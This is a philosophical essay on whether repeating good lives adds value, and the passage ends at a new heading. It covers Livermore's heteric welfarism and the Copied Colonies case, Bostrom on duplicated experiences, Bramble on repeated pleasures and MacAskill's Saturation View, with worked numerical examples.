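Even a precise and convincing account of organic unity might not rule out a monoculture. Suppose a civilisation designs the best possible society of 10 billion people. Its members have different talents and friendships and argue about art, and its history has a satisfying shape. The society is an organic unity on Moore's definition, and it would do well on Nozick's measure. If the ordinary matter in our galaxy and its surroundings could make about 3 × 10³⁹ people, as estimated earlier, the civilisation could build about 3 × 10²⁹ exact copies of this society, each of which would also meet Moore's definition.

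A holist might reply that the universe is also a whole, and that a universe of identical societies has no more diversity than a single society. But she then has to decide which wholes count. If we add up the values of the societies, 3 × 10²⁹ copies are enormously better than one. If we value only the universe as a whole, the copies may add nothing, in which case a civilisation that had built one excellent society would have no reason to build a second like it. Neither Moore nor Nozick provides a rule for choosing between these two methods.

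She might also suggest joining the societies together. Hurka observes that if organic unity is valuable, combining two unities into a larger one creates more value than they had apart. Whether this favours one enormous whole depends on how value grows with size. Suppose a whole that uses r units of resources is worth rᵏ. With 100 units, a hundred separate wholes of one unit each are worth 100 together. A single whole is worth about 158 if k is 1.1, so combining them is better, but only about 63 if k is 0.9, so they should stay separate.

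Distance probably limits how far combining parts can help. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so people on opposite sides could not converse or work together as neighbours do. If wholes stop becoming more valuable per unit of resources beyond a certain size, the civilisation will get the most value by finding the best whole of that size and repeating it. A holist who objects to that future has to claim that a second copy of an excellent society adds less value than the first, which organic unity allows but does not establish.

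## Copied space colonies: whether repeating a good life adds less than a new one

It is hard to judge whether a second copy of an excellent society adds less than the first when the copies also differ from other societies in safety, happiness or number. A thought experiment in *Valuing Diversity*, by the legal scholar Michael Livermore (2024), removes most of these differences.

In Copied Colonies, an advanced society plans to settle other solar systems. None of the planets is habitable, so each ship will orbit a star and become a permanent home for about a million people at a time. The star will provide all the energy the colony needs. Only frozen embryos can make the journey, so robots will raise the first generation, who will then have families of their own.

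The society has two options. Under the Identical Plan, it selects a single set of a million fertilised eggs, splits each egg into many identical twins, and puts one complete set on every ship. Under the Unique Plan, every ship has its own founders. Identical ships are much easier to produce, so the Identical Plan settles more stars and more people get to live.

Each ship carries a million different people, and nobody ever meets their copy on another ship. Livermore assumes the colonies will stay extremely similar for a very long time. Real colonies probably wouldn't, because chance differences in who marries whom would soon add up. But without this assumption, both plans would lead to varied futures.

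### Removing the other reasons for variety

Varied colonies are safer, because if one population cannot cope with a disease or a political crisis, its copies probably can't either. Livermore therefore stipulates that the Identical Plan includes enough extra colonies to outweigh this risk, even for someone quite cautious.

The colonists might also think less of their work if they knew that people on a thousand other ships were writing nearly the same novels. Livermore stipulates that they know this and don't mind. A critic could answer that they ought to mind, and that on some theories of welfare their lives go worse whether they mind or not. Livermore blocks this reply by assuming that welfare consists in pleasure or in getting what one actually wants, rather than what one would want after ideal reflection.

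He also assumes that both plans distribute welfare in the same way. The Identical Plan then has more total welfare, and the Unique Plan has more varied lives.

Livermore compares this to a society where nobody dislikes inequality and an extra dollar benefits a rich person as much as a poor one. Redistributing money there would not increase total welfare, but an egalitarian would still see a reason to do it. Similarly, he thinks there can be a reason to prefer the Unique Plan even though it produces less welfare. But he asks only whether the Identical Plan is worse in any respect. Someone could agree that it is and still choose it, so the case does not show how much welfare is worth giving up for variety.

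### Whether an exact copy feels anything new

Livermore's colonists are only nearly identical, but digital minds could be exact copies. Two reliable computers that run the same program with the same inputs go through exactly the same states. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences, which he calls Duplication, or share one, which he calls Unification. He treats the number of people as a separate question.

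If Unification is true, a trillion exact copies of a blissful mind contain no more bliss than one, so even a hedonist who accepts the total view would have no reason to make a second copy. But she could easily avoid this problem by giving each mind a slightly different experience, and each would then count in full. If 40 background objects in the experience could each be one of two shades, there would be more than a trillion combinations. Unification therefore counts against exact copies but not against a trillion nearly identical minds, so it would disappoint most people who dislike a monoculture.

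Bostrom defends Duplication, partly on ethical grounds. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so a hedonist has no reason to object. Unification would also make it less bad, or not bad at all, to torture someone if an exact copy of her resulting brain state happened to exist elsewhere. Bostrom finds this very implausible.

The problem is worse if the universe is infinite, which he thinks is quite likely. Random physical processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. On Unification, we could never cause any pain or pleasure, because every experience we might cause would already exist.

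Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine science in such a universe. Suppose the radiation left over from the Big Bang is 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Nearly everyone who measures it sees 2.7, while a few people with faulty instruments or confused minds see 3.1. Seeing 2.7 is evidence that the temperature is 2.7 because that experience is much more common when it is. But if each exact kind of experience exists only once, however many brains have it, seeing 2.7 is no more common than seeing 3.1.

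Bostrom's remark about brains in distant galaxies, which Chappell quotes, was also an objection to Unification. If Unification is true, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state found nowhere else, and stop at 10:34, when it enters a state that some distant brain has already been in.

The only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom could find was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. In *One Self* (1990), Zuboff imagines you lying unconscious next to your duplicate while the two of you exchange body parts bit by bit. No single exchange seems to move you to the other side, yet by the end you seem to have switched places. Zuboff concludes that one person has both bodies and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies that this case is about personal identity, and that throughout the exchange there are two working brains, each with its own experience,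 whoever those experiences belong to.

Counting experiences can be difficult. Bostrom imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind. If engineers split every component lengthwise and put insulation between the halves, they get two computers and two minds. If the insulation works only some of the time, he argues, the number of experiences might lie between one and two. Similarly, a computer with unreliable parts that happened to run the program correctly might produce, for example, 0.85 of an experience, which would feel exactly like a whole one. In *Counting Subjects* (2025), Schwitzgebel and Nelson defend a similar view about the number of conscious beings. A civilisation that wanted as many copies as possible would therefore need to know how to count the minds its machines run.

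Bostrom's case for Duplication seems strong, although two of his arguments depend on an infinite universe. If he is right, every copy of a happy life is another happy life. Anyone who thinks the copies add less value must then hold that the same amount of welfare can be worth less when someone else has identical experiences.

### Repeated pleasures within one life

The philosopher Ben Bramble holds a similar view about a single life. He is a hedonist who wants to explain why a lifetime of simple pleasures isn't especially good. His example is Fred Feldman's character Porky, who lives for many years in a pigsty and gets great pleasure from sex with the pigs. Porky feels no pain or boredom, but he has no friends and knows nothing interesting.

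Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, gives two reasons why Porky's life is not high in welfare, however long it lasts. First, the pleasures of love, learning and art are greater than they seem, because they build up slowly and take our attention away from ourselves. Second, purely repeated pleasures, which feel exactly like ones a person has had before, add nothing in themselves to the welfare of her life as a whole. Bodily pleasures soon become repetitive, while every friendship and good novel offers pleasures of a new kind.

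If repeating an experience adds nothing to a life, Haydn's life would be better than the oyster's. Eight million years of the oyster's mild pleasure, if it never changes, would be worth no more than the first taste. The sequence of lives that connects Haydn's to the oyster's would also break down, because doubling the length of a life would improve it only if the extra years contained something new.

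According to Bramble, a hedonist can say that repeated pleasures add less to a person's welfare, even though they feel just as good as the earlier ones. He argues that hedonism requires only that two people who have felt the same pleasures and pains in their lives have the same welfare. It doesn't require welfare to rise in proportion to pleasure.

Bramble considers two everyday counterexamples. Mary enjoys her coffee every morning, and he might smell a gardenia for the hundredth time and feel glad to be alive. He replies that many such pleasures contain something new, such as a different café or a better conversation, and that the rest can still relax us or keep us going until the next new pleasure. Neither reply covers a coffee that feels exactly like yesterday's and leads to nothing else, so Bramble has to say that it is worth nothing to Mary.

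Timmerman and Pereira (2019) argue in *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* that pain is harder for him to deal with. If repeated pains still make a life worse, he is treating pleasure and pain differently without a plausible reason. If they don't, an eternity of pleasure can be no better than an eternity of suffering.

Suppose two people each have an hour of toothache and an hour of bliss on their first day. One then feels the same bliss for ever, and the other the same toothache. Both have felt the same two kinds of experience, so if repetition adds nothing, their lives are equally good.

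Bramble, in *Passé Pains*, accepts that repeated pains are no longer bad in themselves, because a person is harmed by her life including some pain of that kind. He points out that frequent flyers stop minding turbulence, and that a monk may become indifferent to physical pain after many years of meditation. He thinks both are right to be indifferent, because pains of a familiar kind no longer harm them. He would presumably add that endless toothache would cause despair, which is a new kind of pain. He likewise suspects that the suffering of animals in factory farms gets worse and changes in character over time.

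These replies make the theory easier to accept, but they don't remove the problem. If the toothache never changed and never led to despair, Bramble would have to say it was no worse than the bliss. The milder claim that repeated pleasures add less than new ones is much more plausible. It doesn't require repeated pains to be harmless, though someone who treats pains differently from pleasures still has to explain why.

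Even if Bramble is right, his theory doesn't count against the Identical Plan, because it concerns what is new in a person's own life. A colonist who falls in love for the first time has a new experience, even if her twins on a thousand other ships have it too.

### Heteric welfarism

Livermore therefore applies the milder claim to whole worlds. He calls his view heteric welfarism, from the Greek for "different", and holds that a world with more varied experiences is better, other things being equal. Views on which variety makes no difference, such as the total view, are homic, from the Greek for "same".

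Livermore thinks the variety of experiences matters in the same way as equality. Egalitarians care how welfare is distributed among people, and heteric welfarists also care how it is distributed among kinds of experience. On this view, welfare could still be the only good. Unlike Baum and Owe, he does not value variety among objects or species for its own sake.

Livermore supports heteric welfarism by comparing it with the total view. On the total view, it is good for there to be more happy people, so the amount of good matters as well as how well each life goes. Heteric welfarism adds that it is good for there to be more kinds of happy life. Livermore finds both views more life-affirming than the average view.

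A hedonist can point out that an extra happy person has a life that is good for her, while an extra kind of life need not make anyone better off. The heteric welfarist may have to make some people's lives worse for the sake of variety that benefits nobody, which violates the Pareto principle.

Livermore also has to decide whether variety matters among experiences or among whole lives. He imagines two worlds in which three people each have three experiences, drawn from X, Y and Z.

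| | Abe | Betty | Caleb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left World | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Y | X, Z, Z |
| Right World | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |

Each experience occurs three times in each world, so the worlds are equally varied if we judge variety by experiences. If we judge it by lives, Left World is more varied, because no two people in it have the same life. Livermore thinks judging by lives is more natural, since the experiences within a life are too closely connected to separate.

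Right World shows that variety within lives can conflict with variety between them. If everyone picks the most varied life available, everyone may end up with the same life.

### Measuring how different lives are

A measure based only on what Stirling calls variety and balance gives two species of ant the same diversity score as an ant and a monkey. Livermore prefers the economist Martin Weitzman's index, which is based on how different things are from each other.

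As Livermore describes it, the calculation starts with any member of a set, then repeatedly adds whichever remaining member is closest to one already included. The diversity of the set is the sum of the distances at each step.

Suppose life A and life B differ by 1, and each differs from life C by 10. If we start with A, B adds 1 to the score because it is 1 away from A. C then adds 10 because it is 10 away from both, so the set scores 11. Starting with C gives 10 and then 1, also 11. An exact copy of A is at distance 0 from A, so adding one copy or a trillion leaves the score at 11.

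On this measure, the Identical Plan is no more diverse than a single ship. To compare the two plans, we also have to decide how much diversity is worth. Suppose the society can build either 1,000 identical colonies or 600 unique ones, and each colony has 1 unit of welfare. If each unique colony's distance from the others adds d units of value, the Identical Plan is worth about 1,000 units and the Unique Plan about 600 × (1 + d), so the Unique Plan is better if d is more than about two-thirds.

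But d would probably fall as the number of colonies grew, because the ten-thousandth unique colony is likely to resemble an earlier one more closely than the tenth did. The society would then do best to start with unique colonies and switch to copies once another unique colony would add less than two-thirds of a unit. If it could settle billions of stars, most of its colonies might be copies.

If the universe is infinite and already contains every possible human experience, a new colony adds no diversity. Bostrom used this kind of argument against Unification, but it is also a problem for heteric welfarism. Livermore's defenders would have to count only the diversity of some region, such as the part of the universe we can affect, and explain why experiences elsewhere don't matter.

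The index can also fall when a new kind of life is added, as if the world had become less diverse. Three lives that each differ from the others by 1 score 2. If we add a fourth life at a distance of about 0.58 from each of them, the score falls to about 1.73, because the calculation now connects the other three through the new life. One way to fix this is to try every order of adding the lives and use the highest total, which is about 2.58 for these four.

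The index also needs a measure of the distance between lives. Livermore suggests treating each life as a distribution over possible experiences and using a statistical measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over both directions. For example, if one person spends 90 per cent of her time on music and 10 per cent on walking, and another does the reverse, the distance between them is about 1.76. If one splits her time 60–40 and the other 50–50, it is only about 0.02.

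This measure becomes infinite if one life contains any experience that the other lacks, even for a second. It also ignores order, so a life that steadily improves counts as the same as one that declines through the same stages. Livermore offers the formula only as a possibility, and thinks the general idea can guide rough judgements without it. For example, most people would agree that a horse's experiences are more like a cat's than an octopus's.

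### Who gets the medicine

Valuing variety in itself can mean treating some people as more important than others. In Livermore's Lifesaving Medicine case, there is enough medicine to save either a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform group. Heteric welfarism gives a reason to save the small group. If variety is more than a tie-breaker, it could also be better to save nine members of the small group than ten of the large one.

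Livermore considers whether people might agree to this as a kind of insurance, before knowing which group they would belong to. He concludes that they wouldn't, because someone with rare experiences may be rich and powerful and need no compensation. He accepts that equal respect for people may matter more than diversity here.

He thinks diversity is more likely to matter when the choice is about whom to create. In his Fertility Treatment case, doctors must decide whether to give a scarce treatment to would-be parents from the small group or the large one. Their choice affects existing people less, and it changes who will be born.

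The same distinction would help in a universe of copies. Suppose a colonist with a thousand living twins and a colonist with none both need the last dose of a drug. On Weitzman's index, the death of the colonist with twins would barely reduce diversity, but she has done nothing to deserve lower priority. The society could value diversity when it chose which colonies to found and treat the colonists equally once they were alive. The Identical and Unique Plans are choices about whom to create, so equal respect for existing people doesn't count against the Unique Plan.

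The index also gives less support to saving a rare culture than it appears to. Suppose a culture has 100 members who differ from one another by 1 and from everyone else by 10. The first 99 deaths each lower the score by 1, and the last lowers it by 10. By this measure, most of the culture's distinctiveness would survive if one member did, although in practice a culture needs many people.

### Wild animals

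Livermore also imagines a Managed Nature Program, which would give wild animals contraceptives and feed predators a vegetarian diet, with toys to chase instead of prey. If it reduced suffering more cheaply than new welfare rules for farms, which cost $1,000 for each unit of suffering they prevent, someone who cared only about suffering would fund it first. Livermore thinks variety could be a reason to choose the farm rules, because managed animals would be partly domesticated and their experiences less varied.

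This choice would leave the animals worse off. A gazelle does not benefit from living differently from a cow, and without the programme a lion may eat it alive.

Livermore doesn't think suffering adds to the value of variety. If it did, an unusual and miserable life could be better than a common and happy one. He therefore counts only variety among positive experiences and treats suffering the same whether it is common or rare. This avoids Bramble's problem with repeated pain and fits Bostrom's judgement about copying a brain in pain. It also means the case against managing nature has to rest on what is good in wild lives, such as hunting, courtship and migration, not on the experience of being hunted.

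Since similar lives add little to Weitzman's score, people might preserve most of that variety by leaving a few large regions wild and managing the rest. Variety would then justify much less suffering than if every wild population had to stay as it is.

### Big World and Big Boring World

Livermore's view also affects how he judges a large population with lives barely worth living. He compares Small World, where 100,000 people have excellent and varied lives, with Big World, where many more people have equally varied lives that are barely worth living. He thinks it isn't obvious that preferring Big World is repugnant, because its people are still individuals with their own struggles and satisfactions. Big Boring World has even more people and less variety, and he allows that it could be better still.

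Suppose a life in Small World has a welfare of 100, a life in either of the other two has a welfare of 0.01, and we add the value of variety to total welfare.

| | People | Total welfare | Value of variety | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small World | 100,000 | 10 million | 5 million | 15 million |
| Big World | 1.1 billion | 11 million | 5 million | 16 million |
| Big Boring World | 2 billion | 20 million | 1 million | 21 million |

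Under this rule, a large enough population can make up for any loss of variety, including among the colonies. If the Unique Plan is worth 1,020 and the Identical Plan 1,000, adding 21 more copies to the Identical Plan would reverse the ranking. Heteric welfarism in this form raises the number of copies needed to justify a monoculture but does not rule one out.

Livermore mentions two ways to change this. As variety falls, it could take ever more extra people to make up for each further loss, or there could be a minimum level of variety below which no number of extra people would be enough. He does not choose between them. A minimum would stop a society from making every colony a copy, but if it were low, the society could meet it with a few thousand unique colonies and fill the rest of the galaxy with copies of the same million people.

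## Variety against Homogeneity: the Saturation View

Under Livermore's simplest rule, enough extra copies can make up for any loss of variety. MacAskill's Saturation View prevents this by limiting how much one kind of experience can contribute in total, however many times a civilisation repeats it. MacAskill set out the view in a Forethought draft in April 2026 and is turning it into a paper with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, which he expects to differ from the draft in several ways.

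### A proof in favour of copies

MacAskill compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, and people differ widely in their bodies, personalities, interests and accomplishments. The best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but two principles common to nearly all theories of population ethics imply that Homogeneity is better.

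- Pareto: if two worlds contain the same people, and everyone is at least as well off in the first and someone is better off, then the first world is better.
- Anonymity: if two worlds have the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Suppose Variety contains just three people, with welfare 98, 99 and 100. The proof has three steps.

1. Raise everyone's welfare to 100 without making them any more alike. By Pareto, this new world is better than Variety.
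2. Homogeneity also has three people at 100. By Anonymity, it is exactly as good as the new world.
3. So Homogeneity is better than Variety.

The same steps work for any number of people. They explain why theories that disagree about much else agree here. Homogeneity has the higher total and average, and it is perfectly equal.

On the Saturation View, the first step is sound but the second fails, because the three copies are all of one kind. Pareto also fails in some other cases where making people better off makes them more alike. MacAskill therefore keeps both principles only for comparisons where the kinds of lives stay the same.

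The proof also assumes that copies could be as well off as the original. A reader of MacAskill's follow-up to the Forethought draft pointed out that good relationships may require people to differ, so a friendship with one's own clone would be worth less. People in a homogeneous population would then be worse off. But the reader recognised that a civilisation could copy whole communities instead, and found a universe of improved Earths much less troubling than a universe of clones.

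MacAskill writes that he knows of no existing formal theory that captures the value of variety. Livermore had already defended that value in 2024 and suggested a way to measure it, but he left open how much weight variety should have relative to welfare. In his replies to readers, MacAskill accepts that the idea is old and claims only to have developed it into a specific formal theory and shown that the theory helps with other problems. That claim is consistent with Livermore's earlier work.

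### Why variety might matter in itself

MacAskill accepts that variety is useful, and that people who are unsure what is valuable have a reason to hedge. He doubts that these reasons fully explain the preference for Variety.

In his first argument, MacAskill asks us to imagine a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything anyone has felt. Suppose a civilisation could use the same resources to produce another moment that is slightly better. If it cares only about total welfare, it will repeat the second moment almost endlessly, and nobody will ever experience the first. This seems to him a tremendous loss.

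A critic can explain this feeling, like other preferences for variety, as habit. The example also does not support a varied universe, since a civilisation could produce the first moment once and devote all its other resources to the second. To support Variety, MacAskill must also claim that each repetition adds less value than the one before.

The second argument is about a single, extremely long life. A person can either relive the best possible experience forever or have many different wonderful experiences, and she will never be bored either way. MacAskill thinks most people would choose the varied life. He then applies a test of impartiality that the philosophers C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare also used, comparing two worlds by imagining that you will live every life in each of them, one after another. If you would want variety within that sequence of lives, you have a reason to want variety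 across different people's lives.

However, someone who lived through Homogeneity in this way would begin each life with no memory of the others. She would be like a person who must choose between two experiences tonight and cannot remember having had either. Many people would pick the better one. If people want a varied life partly so that they can remember it and look back on it as a whole, their preference for variety may not carry over to worlds.

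MacAskill also argues that the first instance of something can have special value. Michelangelo's *David* seems worth more than any replica, and reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. Perhaps lives and experiences are similar. But people may prize the original *David* for its connection with a famous person, as they do Napoleon's hat, and the first explorers to reach the Pole faced dangers that modern visitors do not. Neither explanation is a reason to think that a second happy life is worth less than the first.

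Finally, he argues that a theory that values variety can avoid several famous problems in population ethics. Whether it does depends on the details of the theory.

### How the theory scores a world

The theory sorts experiences into types by qualities such as emotional tone, complexity and what they are about, but not by how much welfare they have. Similar types lie close together on a map, which MacAskill compares to a colour wheel lit from above by tiny lamps. Each good experience sends current to the lamp above its type and to those nearby.

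The current reaching a point on the map is its intensity. For a point s, the intensity from good experiences is

I⁺(s) = u₁σ(t₁, s) + u₂σ(t₂, s) + …

Here u₁ is the welfare of the first experience and t₁ is its type. The number σ is 1 at the experience's own type and falls to 0 for types that are too different from it. The theory calculates the intensity of bad experiences, I⁻(s), separately in the same way.

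A saturation function φ then converts intensity into brightness. It starts at 0 and rises ever more slowly towards 1, which it never reaches. The value of a world is

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s),

where C(s) is the most value that can come from point s, and μ measures the size of each region. In other words, we multiply the brightness at each point by the most that point could be worth, add up the results over the whole map, and subtract the corresponding total for suffering.

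On the Saturation View, similar experiences fall in the same region of the space of possible experiences, so a civilisation cannot create much variety by changing a background colour. If Unification were true, that change would be enough to make each copy count in full. On this view, a second copy adds almost as much value as the first, whether it is exact or slightly altered, but each copy adds less as more accumulate. MacAskill tried basing his theory on Unification but gave up the idea because the best future would then consist of a huge number of nearly identical lives.

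### A map with nine types

MacAskill illustrates the theory with a grid of nine cells, each representing one type of experience. The eight outer types are strong, meaning that every experience of these types has a welfare of at least 0.01 or at most −0.01. The central type is weak, meaning that its experiences have a welfare strictly between −0.01 and 0.01. A strong experience divides its welfare equally among its own cell and the cells that touch it, including diagonally, while a weak one affects only its own cell. The saturation function is φ(x) = x/(x + 1), and each cell can contribute at most 1.

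A monoculture reaches the most cells, six of the nine, if it uses a type in the middle of one side. Its value therefore stays below 6, whereas a world with all eight strong types can approach 9. The table compares the two for different amounts of total welfare, assuming the varied world spreads its welfare evenly across the strong types.

| Total welfare | One type | Eight types |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
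| 60 | 5.45 | 7.71 |
| 600 | 5.94 | 8.85 |
| No limit | Always below 6 | Approaches 9 |

Sixty units spread over eight types are worth more than any amount of welfare in one type.

### Dividing resources between two types

A simpler example shows how the theory affects the use of resources. Suppose there are only two types, too different to light each other's region. If a type has x units of welfare in total, it contributes

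50x / (50 + x)

to the value of the world. Each unit of resources yields 1.0 unit of welfare if spent on the first type and 0.9 if spent on the second.

| Resources | All on the first type | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 33.3 | 48.7 |

With 1 unit, the first type is still far from its ceiling, so the civilisation should spend the whole unit on it because it is more efficient, as on the total view. With 100 units, an even split is much better than spending everything on the first type, although it produces only 95 units of welfare instead of 100. The civilisation should spend only on the first type until it has spent about 2.7 units, and then start on the second. If the second type yielded only 0.1 per unit, it should wait until it had spent about 108. Under this theory, a civilisation would start with the most efficient experiences and add less efficient ones as its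 resources grew.

How soon a civilisation would diversify depends on how many copies it takes to get most of a type's possible value. MacAskill prefers a version on which this number is enormous, such as one where a type needs trillions of trillions of trillions of copies, or 10³⁶, to get halfway to its ceiling. If we replace the 50 in the formula with 10³⁶, a second type one per cent less efficient would get no resources until there were about 5 × 10³³ copies of the first. A civilisation of 3 × 10³⁹ people, the earlier estimate for our galaxy and its surroundings, would therefore still do best with many types. But one that settled a million planets with 10 billion people each should make everyone a copy of the same person if that was even slightly more efficient. This version therefore gives little support to someone who objects to a planet of clones.

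MacAskill supposes that any one type of life or experience covers only a tiny part of the space of possible types, so approaching the maximum value would take trillions of trillions of different types. He told readers of the Forethought draft that even a diverse future full of joy could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all its lives were human or descended from human ones. Much of the value might require minds very unlike ours. That would support Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, because a civilisation could keep everything people enjoy and still miss most of the possible value.

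MacAskill also suggests that variety might be a moral public good, something many people want but nobody has enough reason to provide alone. If each group of future beings tried to make its own lives as good as possible, they might all converge on the same life. Groups that valued variety could instead agree to live differently from one another.

### Blocking the Mere Addition Paradox

Parfit's argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, which began with 100 people at welfare 10, gives rise to what philosophers call the Mere Addition Paradox. It combines three plausible principles:

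- It doesn't make a world worse to improve everyone's life and add more people with lives worth living.
- If two worlds have the same people, the one with higher average welfare and less inequality is better.
- Some world of excellent lives is better than any world of lives barely worth living.

Applying the first two in turn leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, which contradicts the third. MacAskill accepts the first two only when the types stay the same, and uses the nine-cell grid to show that all three are then compatible.

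He starts with a world that has 10⁴⁹ experiences of each strong type, all with welfare 10, so its value is very close to 9. Adding 10¹⁰⁰ weak experiences with welfare 0.001, and making the strong ones a little better, improves it slightly. The next step would replace all of these with a more equal population of weak experiences that had higher average welfare and was just as varied. No such population exists on this grid, because weak experiences all belong to the central type, and a world with only that type would always be worth less than 1.

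This argument relies on what MacAskill calls low-welfare confinement, the assumption that barely good experiences can never contribute as much in total as better ones can. The ceiling on value is not enough without it. Suppose weak experiences could be of any type and lit the map in the same way as strong ones. Then 6 million of them, each with a welfare of 0.001 and spread over the eight outer types, would have 6,000 units of welfare and a value of about 8.98. The earlier world with 600 units of strong welfare is worth 8.85. Worlds of excellent lives are always worth less than 9, so a large enough world of weak experiences would be better than any of them.

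MacAskill defends the assumption in two ways. First, he says we can design the map to reflect only variety worth having. If a universe of barely good experiences seems a terrible loss, we have reason to give those experiences a small part of the map. This makes the theory fit our judgements, but it cannot persuade someone who doubts that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant.

Second, he argues that weak experiences are less varied than strong ones. A bike ride can be only just pleasant, but he thinks creative insight and a sense of the sublime cannot be that faint. This is questionable, since solving an easy crossword clue seems to bring a very faint flash of insight. The formal version of the theory can also confine weak experiences by letting each one light a smaller area than a strong experience of the same type. A critic might reasonably ask what justifies this, apart from the wish to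 avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

A reader of the shorter Forethought summary asked why value should reach a ceiling instead of growing ever more slowly without limit, as a logarithm does. A logarithm would bring back the Repugnant Conclusion at much larger populations. MacAskill defends the ceiling on the grounds that there is only so much of the map to light. That explains why the number of regions might be finite, but not why the value of each region must have a maximum.

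Other theories limit the value of large populations in different ways. *Eigenism* (2026) divides the credit for anything that people have in common equally among everyone who shares it, so a vast population of barely happy newcomers can add only a limited amount. Variable-value theories make each extra life count for less as a population grows. But *Calibrating variable-value population ethics* finds that, under plausible assumptions about how many people will ever live and how well off they are, such theories have implications that should seem repugnant to anyone who rejects the total view because of the Repugnant Conclusion. This result may not apply to the Saturation View, which is a different kind of theory, but it shows that a theory can avoid Parfit's original example and still have similar problems.

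### Rollercoaster lives

A life can be barely worth living because it contains nothing but faint pleasures, or because its great joys only just outweigh its great pains. Parfit called the second kind rollercoaster lives. They can include every type of joy, so keeping welfare low does not limit their variety.

MacAskill prefers to apply the theory to experiences, not whole lives. Suppose a vast number of people have joys of all eight strong types, while their pains belong to one type in a corner of the grid, where an experience lights four cells. The joys bring the positive total close to 9, and the pains can subtract at most 4, so the world is worth about 5 even if each person's pains almost cancel out her joys. By comparison, excellent lives with a total welfare of 6 are worth about 3.5.

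A reader of Forethought's summary thought the problem was worse than this. The reader argued that if any computation of the right sort produces an experience, people could have endlessly complicated lives in which every experience was unique. The theory would then count each experience in full and so imply the Very Repugnant Conclusion, that enough barely good lives can make up for any number of lives of extreme suffering. Part of this objection fails, because the theory limits the total value of the whole map, however complicated the experiences become.

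MacAskill accepts a version of the Repugnant Conclusion with rollercoaster lives, which he does not find repugnant, and he is commissioning research into what most people think. If the theory were applied to whole lives, it could count all rollercoaster lives as similar. But he thinks it would then imply that we should help people with very unusual lives before people with ordinary ones, even if the ordinary people were worse off and we could help them more.

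### Tiny chances and infinite worlds

MacAskill's ceiling also prevents what he calls fanaticism, which is preferring a minuscule chance of an enormous benefit to the certainty of an excellent outcome. In the nine-cell example, a gamble with a chance p of some outcome, and otherwise nothing, is always worth less than 9p, so it needs more than a two-thirds chance of success to beat a guaranteed value of 6, whatever the prize. The total view has no such limit. Suppose someone can repeatedly accept a 0.1 per cent risk of losing everything in return for ten times as much welfare. On the total view, she should accept every time, though after 50,000 rounds her chance of having anything left is about 2 in 10²². On the Saturation View, she should stop when ten times as much welfare would no longer increase the value of the world by 0.1 per cent. If all her welfare were in one cell, she would stop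 at an intensity of about 900.

The Saturation View also gives a finite value to worlds with infinitely many lives. On the total view, adding a few very different good lives to an infinite monoculture makes it no better, since the total is already infinite. On the Saturation View it does make the world better, because the new lives add new types of experience. But in the infinite universe Bostrom describes, every type of experience might already exist infinitely many times. Each type would then already contribute as much value as it could, and nothing we did would make the universe better. MacAskill thinks our own universe may well be like this. He leans towards using hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. An extra happy life could then still make such a universe infinitesimally better, but some comparisons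 would depend on arbitrary mathematical choices.

### When distant lives affect the value of nearby ones

The total view is separable, meaning that people unaffected by a choice never change which option is better. The Saturation View is not separable, as the formula with a ceiling of 50 shows. Suppose a civilisation can create either 10 units of welfare of the first type or 9 of the second. In an empty universe, the first option is worth 8.3 and the second 7.6. If distant aliens have already created 100 units of the first type, the first option adds only 1.0 while the second still adds 7.6, so the second is now better.

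Philosophers call the general worry the Egyptology objection, because views open to it imply that we might need to know how well off the ancient Egyptians were before deciding whether to have children. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears raise it against the sum of averages view, which adds up the average welfare of each generation. They object that the value of adding a life still depends on other lives that seem irrelevant. Tarsney is also MacAskill's co-author on the Saturation View, which faces a version of the same objection.

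MacAskill replies that anyone who values variety has to give up separability, since whether a life adds variety depends on what other lives there are. He also argues that his theory violates separability only in unusual cases. If two populations contain very different kinds of lives, their combined value is the sum of their separate values. Ancient Egyptians would therefore matter to our choice only if the people we might create were very similar to them. If our past contained trillions of exact copies of one Egyptian society, he thinks it would be natural to prefer making something new.

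For a more typical case, Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that many non-separable theories nearly agree with separable ones when the background population, which our choices do not affect, is large enough. They argue that the real background is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population. Their results don't cover the Saturation View, because they consider only theories on which value depends just on how many beings have each level of welfare. But something similar should hold for it. Against a large background, each small addition of a given type is worth a nearly constant amount, so the Saturation View would be close to the total view with a different exchange rate for each type. In the example with aliens, a unit of welfare of the first type would count for about 0.11 and a unit of the second for nearly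 1.

Critics are especially troubled that a person's deep and joyful life adds almost nothing to the value of the world if enough people elsewhere have lives like hers. One of MacAskill's readers, an identical twin, asked whether he counted for less than other people. The view does not imply that a life is any less good for the person who lives it, and if copies keep nearly all their value until there are trillions of trillions of them, having a twin makes no practical difference. But MacAskill cannot dismiss an objection to his theory just because it involves enormous numbers, since the objection to the Repugnant Conclusion relies on them too.

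MacAskill also has a more speculative defence. Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories and character. If an exact psychological copy of someone appeared by chance on another planet, MacAskill thinks it might count as her. Perhaps experiences should reduce one another's value only when they belong to lives connected in this way. The value of one experience would then depend on others much as the value of a moment depends on the rest of the same life, which fewer people find strange.

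### Better for nobody

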